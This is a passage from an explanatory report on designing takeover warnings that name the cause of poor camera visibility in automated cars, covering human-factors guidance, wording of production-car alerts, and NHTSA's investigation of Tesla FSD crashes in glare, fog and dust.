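Every version included speech, so the experiment can't show whether speech is better than a tone. But it suggests that someone already listening to other voices may miss a warning given only in speech, and that adding vibration can solve this problem.

### Why a cause needs words

A car can convey urgency without words. The 2016 handbook by Campbell and colleagues lists sound properties that reliably make a warning seem more urgent, such as six pulses per second instead of 1.5, or a pitch of 800 hertz instead of 200. Listeners tend to react faster to such sounds. But a warning can also be too urgent. In one simulator experiment that the handbook cites, drivers crashed least when they heard a loud "Caution" or a quiet "Danger", and most when they heard a loud "Danger".

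No pitch or rhythm means "low light", so drivers would have to learn a tone for it. The handbook advises using at most four distinct tones, and separate tones for darkness, fog, glare and a dirty lens would use all four, leaving none for a collision. Drivers would also hear some of them too rarely to remember what they mean. An everyday sound avoids this problem if drivers already link it to the hazard, as they link the sound of a rumble strip to drifting out of the lane, but darkness, fog and glare make no sound that a warning could imitate.

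Vibration can convey more than a simple alarm. In *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), people played Fruit Ninja in a simulated Level 4 car while different vibrations signalled five road and traffic scenarios. They answered more questions about the situation correctly than people without the vibrations, did about as well in the game and didn't find the signals disruptive. They also looked up less often, which is an advantage if the car will keep driving, but a driver about to take over on a dark road has to look up. Drivers also have to learn what the vibrations mean, and Pandey first had to test which patterns people could tell apart.

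Drivers need no such training to understand speech. In one experiment that Kim and colleagues reviewed, 17 people read a magazine until the car beeped, and in some takeovers a voice then explained the request. The review's example is "Unclear lane ahead, please take over soon", which names a cause close to an input condition. Drivers did not look up sooner with the voice, since the beep had already made them look up, but they put their hands on the wheel sooner and found the system more useful. The experiment doesn't show whether the named cause or the additional speech made the difference.

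A symbol could also work, such as a car with a shaded area on its left. Unlike speech, it stays on the screen for a driver who missed it the first time. But drivers could think the shaded area means a blind spot, so the manufacturer would have to either test whether they understand the symbol or add text.

### Early notice at dusk, a single alert for glare

A car can give its message in stages if it predicts early enough that the driver will have to take over. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) reports a simulator experiment in which 32 people approached freeway exits, where the automation reached its operating limits. The car either made a single request or gave information, then a warning, then a command. It used speech, moving graphics or both.

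With three stages, drivers were quicker to look at the road and take over. They were also better prepared, trusted the car more and reported less mental workload. Performance improved most among women and among drivers who waited for the command before responding. The second group is more relevant to a warning about darkness, because its improvement suggests that early information helps even drivers who don't act on it at first. The three stages probably also gave drivers more notice, so the result doesn't show that dividing up the message is useful in itself.

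At dusk, the car has to predict when the light will become too poor. If the left side of the image has a brightness of 38, is losing 4 units a minute and must stay above 36 for the detector to work, the car has 30 seconds left:

(38 − 36) / 4 = 0.5 minutes

If the reading of 38 could be wrong by 1 unit either way, the true time is between 15 and 45 seconds, so a countdown on the screen would be falsely precise. The word "soon" would be better.

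Street lamps make the prediction harder. When the car passes the last lamp on its left, the left side of the image goes dark within a second or two, even if the sky is darkening slowly. The car can warn the driver early only if a map or data from a previous journey shows where the lamps end.

Glare often comes without notice. A car that rounds a bend into low sun may lose its camera image at once. The 2016 handbook by Campbell and colleagues recommends a single warning when a situation develops too quickly for a cautionary stage, because a caution that turns into an alarm almost immediately can confuse drivers. For sudden glare, the car should therefore say only "take over" and show the cause as text, which the driver can read later or ignore. The car could predict some glare from the position of the sun and the direction of the road, but clouds and trees would make many of those predictions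 wrong.

The early notice and the command can also use different channels. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, distinguish the channel that carries the command from any channel that only prepares the driver. In their small experiment, a peppermint scent prepared the driver and a sound always carried the command. When the scent came early, drivers reported noticing it in only two of eight trials. Missing the scent this often is acceptable only because the sound carries the command, which the driver must notice.

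The best timing and display may also depend on the surroundings. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) tested giving drivers 4, 8 and 12 seconds to take over, and compared warnings in the driver's line of sight with warnings on a tablet beside the wheel. When the surroundings are complex but there is no immediate hazard, they propose giving the driver more time and putting the warning in the line of sight. A busy street at dusk fits that description, although a driver looking down at a phone might not see the warning.

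### What official guidance says about wording

In NHTSA's handbook, Campbell and colleagues measure the length of a message in information units, roughly its key words. "Vehicle ahead. Merge to the right" has four: vehicle, ahead, merge and right. When a collision is imminent, they allow one unit, such as "Danger", spoken at 200 words a minute. A cautionary message, such as "Vehicle ahead—slow down", can have two to four units at 150 to 200 words a minute. Any text on the screen should repeat the spoken words. A tone before speech may delay the driver's response, so designers should use one only if there is evidence that it helps.

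In a second handbook, *Human Factors Design Guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving*, Campbell, Brown and colleagues (2018) advise telling drivers when to take over, why, and, if a specific action is needed, how. In an emergency, the message can be just "take control". They also recommend plain terms describing what the system does instead of how its sensors work. For example, a manual should explain that the car looks for lane markings and leave out the "near-infrared camera". By the same principle, "low light" is better than "insufficient image luminance".

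Both handbooks rely heavily on studies of crash warnings for people who were already driving. According to the 2018 handbook, there was little research on the higher levels of automation, so its rules are informed advice, not results from tests of takeover requests. A takeover request with 10 seconds left also falls between the 2016 handbook's two categories, because the driver must act but doesn't have to brake within a second.

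### Condition, consequence or action

A message limited to four units can't include all of the condition, its location, its consequence and the action, so designers have to choose among them. The table counts units as the 2016 handbook does and assumes 150 words a minute.

| Spoken warning | What it names | Units | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take over." | Action | 1 | 0.8 s |
| "Take over. Slow down, low light." | Two actions and the condition | 4 | 2.4 s |
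| "Take over. Low light on the left." | Action, condition and location | 4 | 2.8 s |
| "Take over. I may miss people on the left." | Action, consequence and location | 4 | 3.6 s |
| "Take over. Low light on the left. I may miss people." | All four | 6 | 4.4 s |

Naming the condition is best supported as a way to teach drivers the system's limits, based on fog experiments by Matsuo and colleagues. The 2018 handbook by Campbell and colleagues suggests that knowing the reason may also make a driver less likely to switch the automation back on while the problem persists. On a half-lit road with no visible obstacle, a driver who has heard only "take over" might well switch it back on immediately.

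The consequence, "I may miss people", tells the driver why the darkness matters and fits the advice to describe what the system does. But none of the experiments on warnings tested such a phrase with drivers, and the manufacturer has to know that its detector misses people in that light. In a noisy car, a driver could also hear only "people on the left" from "I may miss people on the left" and think that the car has seen somebody there.

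Warnings that name an action have the strongest evidence for changing what drivers do in the next few seconds. In Xie and Yuan's study, drivers did best when the warning recommended an action, and Kim and colleagues describe an experiment in which the message "Check for hazards" led drivers to check their mirrors without delaying the takeover. The danger is that the instruction may be wrong, as it was for the pilots with the faulty icing aid. "Slow down" is a fairly safe instruction on a dark road, unless the driver brakes sharply in front of another vehicle.

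### A warning for the half-lit road

These findings suggest the following warning for a car that can predict the darkness. Researchers have not tested the full sequence.

| When | Signal | Words |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 s before the limit | Soft chime and text | "Low light on the left. Get ready to drive." |
| 10 s before the limit | Seat vibration, speech and matching text | "Take over. Slow down, low light." |
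| Once the automation is back on | Speech | "The camera can miss people beside an unlit road. Be ready after sunset where only one side has lamps." |

The freeway experiment supports giving the notice early, but 30 seconds is a judgement. That timing matches the earlier notice, which participants in Wiehr and colleagues' study preferred. Text suits this stage because the driver doesn't have to act yet and can read it twice.

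The chime is a compromise, because a driver absorbed in a phone would probably miss silent text, but the 2016 handbook by Campbell and colleagues generally advises against sounds for cautionary messages, which can become annoying. The handbook also reports a simulator study in which an early tone slowed drivers' responses to a later tone but sped up their responses to a later vibration. This is a good reason to use a chime for the notice and vibration for the request.

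Only the early notice includes "on the left", because including it in the request could draw the driver's attention away from the rest of the road. This choice is a judgement based on experiments with visual cues.

At 10 seconds, the vibration and the speech start together. Yang and colleagues' results support this combination, and the vibration doesn't delay the words as a tone would. Adding light might make the warning more pleasant, as it did in their experiment. "Take over" comes first so that a driver who waits for the instruction hears it within a second, although the handbook's example puts the condition before the action. Putting the action first is a judgement, and so is "slow down", which is based on stopping distances, not a test of the phrase.

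The explanation comes last because it takes about 8 seconds to say. The fog experiments support explaining the limit after the takeover, and Itoh's work supports describing a scene that drivers can recognise. A driver who doesn't switch the automation back on could read the explanation after parking.

Some drivers will take over before they hear the request. In an experiment described in the 2018 handbook by Campbell and colleagues, a Level 3 car gave a 40-second staged alert, and drivers took control after 17 seconds on average. If drivers responded to the dusk notice in the same way, they would take control an average of 3 seconds before the car was due to speak. The car should stay silent if the driver has already taken over, because people find it rude when a system tells them to do what they are already doing.

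On other evenings, lamps will appear on the left before the request is due, and the text should then disappear silently. The car can avoid some of these unnecessary warnings by waiting until the brightness has fallen steadily for several seconds before showing the text. The delay matters little at dusk because the sky takes minutes to darken.

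## Warnings of poor camera visibility on production cars

Cars on sale already warn their drivers about poor camera images, but the messages are much vaguer than "low light on the left". One Tesla message, "Camera blocked or blinded", can appear because of mud, fog, glare or darkness. Most of these cars have Level 2 or simpler driver assistance, so their drivers should be watching the road when a message appears.

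### Messages in owner's manuals

Owner's manuals give the exact wording of these warnings. Tesla's *Troubleshooting Alerts*, Nissan's 2025 manual for the Leaf and Polestar's manual for a 2021 model all list each message with its possible causes.

| Maker | Message | Causes listed in the manual | Advice in the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | "Camera blocked or blinded", with "Clean camera or wait for it to regain visibility" | Dirt, rain, fog, snow, glare, low light, condensation, monotonous surroundings | Keep driving, and clean the camera later if the alert remains |
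| Tesla | "Cruise control unavailable", with "Reduced front camera visibility" | The same | The same |
| Tesla | "Front camera visibility limited" | Hazy residue on the windscreen | Keep driving, and check the windscreen on arrival |
| Nissan | "Unavailable Low Visibility" | Direct sunlight, or a misted, frozen or dirty windscreen | Wait, or clean the windscreen |
| Nissan | "Not available Visibility is impaired" | Bad weather | Switch the system back on when the weather improves |
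| Polestar | "Windscreen sensor blocked See Manual" | Dirt, ice, thick fog, heavy rain or snow | Clean the windscreen; for fog or heavy rain, "No action" |

None of these messages mentions low light, fog or glare, and none tells the driver whether the problem is on the left or the right. Two of Tesla's messages specify the front camera. Nissan also has a message for a blocked side radar, but it doesn't indicate which side.

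Tesla's list of causes includes "unlit or poorly lit roadways at night", so a Tesla on the half-lit road could display "Camera blocked or blinded". The driver might then suspect dirt. Cleaning the camera, as advised, would not help, and the advice to wait would not lead the driver to watch the dark side of the road.

The message can also be too obvious to help. Motor1's *'The Entire Windshield is Blocked and Blinded'* describes a Cybertruck owner who received the alert "Multiple cameras blocked or blinded" while driving through a snowstorm, and who remarked that the whole windscreen was. He could already see the snow, but the alert didn't identify which cameras had failed.

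Nissan is more specific about other causes. The Leaf can display "Camera Temperature High", "Slippery Road" or "Parking Brake On". A car can measure a temperature or check a switch directly, but sunlight and a dirty windscreen can both make the camera's image unusable, which may be why they share a message. A car that measured brightness separately on each side of the image could be as specific about darkness.

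Even the manuals do not always separate the causes. Nissan's troubleshooting table lists only direct sunlight as a cause of the emergency braking message "Currently Unavailable Poor Visibility", but another part of the same manual adds a fogged or dirty windscreen. A driver who checked only the table might wait for the sun to move when the windscreen needed wiping.

According to Polestar's manual, the message "Windscreen sensor blocked" means that the camera cannot detect vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians or large animals ahead. The message does not explain this, so a driver has to open the manual to find out.

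These messages often appear only after the assistance has stopped. According to Nissan's manual for the Juke, strong sunlight or the high beams of an oncoming car can cancel the steering assistance, and the message "Unavailable Low Visibility" may then appear. A driver who is watching the road and holding the wheel can cope with this, but a Level 3 driver who is watching a film would need the message before the assistance stopped.

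### Tesla's takeover message

Tesla sells a more capable Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which changes lanes, makes turns and stops at traffic lights. When FSD can no longer steer, the car sounds a chime and displays "Self-Driving is Aborting", according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. The driver must then take over the steering immediately. That instruction is in the manual but not in the message, which also doesn't include the cause.

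The same manual allows drivers to use FSD at dusk and in the dark if the headlights are on or set to automatic. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog "can significantly degrade performance". It gives no threshold for any of them, so a driver who has read both pages still doesn't know how dark it must be for performance to degrade.

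Tesla drivers can open a summary of poor camera visibility on their most recent drive, according to Tesla's *Cameras*. The summary could help them learn where and when the cameras work poorly, much as the spoken explanations in Matsuo and colleagues' experiments taught people about fog and curves. But those explanations played automatically, while Tesla's summary is in a service menu that many drivers may never open.

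### Nine crashes in poor visibility

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla's FSD detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time. FSD relies entirely on cameras, because Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021. The first phase of the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and started with four crashes, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

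In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed investigation that covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA is also examining six more incidents that may be related.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023 on an Arizona highway. According to the Chinese news report *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (IT之家, 2026), a Tesla using FSD hit and killed a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare. Pedestrians are rare on such roads, but an accident can put people on foot where poor visibility has already caused a crash.

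In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect the conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA adds that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

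These concerns are based on the available evidence and are not a final ruling that FSD is defective. The documents don't describe the individual alerts. In the July letter, NHTSA asks how many alerts each driver received, whether they included a sound, and how long before the crash the last one came.

### Why late detection makes the reason worthless

Telling the driver the correct cause helps only if the driver has time to use it. The next table shows a car travelling at 80 km/h towards a stationary obstacle. It assumes that the driver takes the average 2.72 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², and that being told the correct cause saves 0.8 seconds, the same invented figure as before.

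| Alert comes this long before the obstacle | Result with a bare alert | Result with a correct cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 4 s | Hits it at 35 km/h | Stops in time |
| 3 s | Hits it at 73 km/h | Hits it at 45 km/h |
| 2 s | Hits it at 80 km/h | Hits it at 78 km/h |
| 1 s | Hits it at 80 km/h | Hits it at 80 km/h |

Naming the cause prevents the collision when the driver has 4 seconds left but makes no difference with 1 second left, and the car would hit the obstacle before it finished saying "low light on the left". Attentive drivers can react quickly, but even the average reaction time of 1.14 seconds reported by four manufacturers is longer than the 1 second available.

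Better wording would have helped little in crashes where the alert came at the last moment, and not at all in crashes where there was no alert. An earlier alert, even without a stated reason, would have been more useful.

In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise a visual obstruction after it first comes into view, how long FSD then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert the assistance ends. NHTSA also asks which conditions FSD cannot recognise at all. Engineers would need the same measurements of these delays to judge whether a car has time to give the driver a reason.

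Tesla could speed up detection by making FSD react to fainter signs of glare, but this would probably cause more false alarms. NHTSA also asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether FSD then missed more real problems. Such changes could make the system less irritating but also slower to warn the driver.

### Tesla's response to the crashes

Tesla submitted its report on the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its detection of poor visibility the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

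Tesla has also tried to improve its camera images. In April 2025, it told investors that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If it works as described, drivers would need fewer glare warnings, but fog and dust would still hide the road. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and for its view on whether the technique would have helped in each crash.

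There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

The agency also asks about Tesla's advertising, because drivers' expectations affect how they understand a warning. The July letter lists 15 public statements, including Tesla's post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla must say whether each one implies more capability than the system has. A driver who believed the post might not take a visibility warning seriously, whatever reason the warning gave.

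The case provides less evidence about ordinary darkness. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights may clear darkness, as wipers may clear rain. But headlights don't always reach the edge of the road, so a pedestrian there could remain invisible to the camera.

### A quieter alert

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reported that Tesla had softened its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA confirmed that an update had changed the alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and asked for Tesla's reasons and any tests of how the change affected safety.

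Removing the chime probably matters more than changing the colour, because drivers notice sounds much more reliably than visual signals. An FSD driver who is watching the road, as they should be, could miss a silent message on the touchscreen.

Tesla may have had a reasonable motive for removing the chime. If the old alert often appeared when FSD was working well, the sound could have annoyed drivers or taught them to ignore it. A silent yellow message can also work as an early notice if an audible warning follows when the driver has to act, and Tesla's manual still specifies a chime for "Self-Driving is Aborting". But NHTSA doubts that the second warning comes in time.

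The quieter alert did not contribute to the fatal crash, which happened in 2023, before the change. Whether it contributed to any of the other crashes depends on when they happened and which software the cars were running. NHTSA has asked for this information.

Tesla's explanation was due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight include the request for a full list of FSD's visibility alerts and the studies behind them, but not the one about the colour and the chime. Tesla's answers do not appear to be public.

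The case was still open at the time of the memo. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which here would mean by about September 2027. It then closes the case or seeks a recall. A recall might not require a workshop visit, since Tesla can change both the detection and the alerts with a software update.

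### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 157 requires Level 3 lane-keeping systems to issue an alert but does not require them to give a reason, even in bad weather. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance in which the driver remains responsible throughout, as at Level 2. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to notify the driver of failures and limits it detects. It does not appear to require the message to name a visual condition, so a phrase as broad as "Low Visibility" could be enough.

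The United States does not apply these UN regulations. In the Tesla case, NHTSA is using its general power to investigate safety defects. It describes the alleged defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and "to warn the driver appropriately". This wording does not specify whether an appropriate warning must include a reason. NHTSA could conclude that FSD warns too late without deciding what the warning should contain.

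A new rule requiring cars to name the cause would not fix this. Under the UN regulations, the duty to alert the driver begins when the car detects the problem, so a car that fails to detect glare would not have to report it. Regulators could instead set a maximum time between an image becoming unreliable and the alert, and test it on a track with artificial glare, fog and darkness. Once cars met that limit, requiring a reason would make more sense, but only for causes that the car can identify reliably. Otherwise manufacturers would have to choose between a phrase that is often wrong and one as vague as "Camera blocked or blinded".
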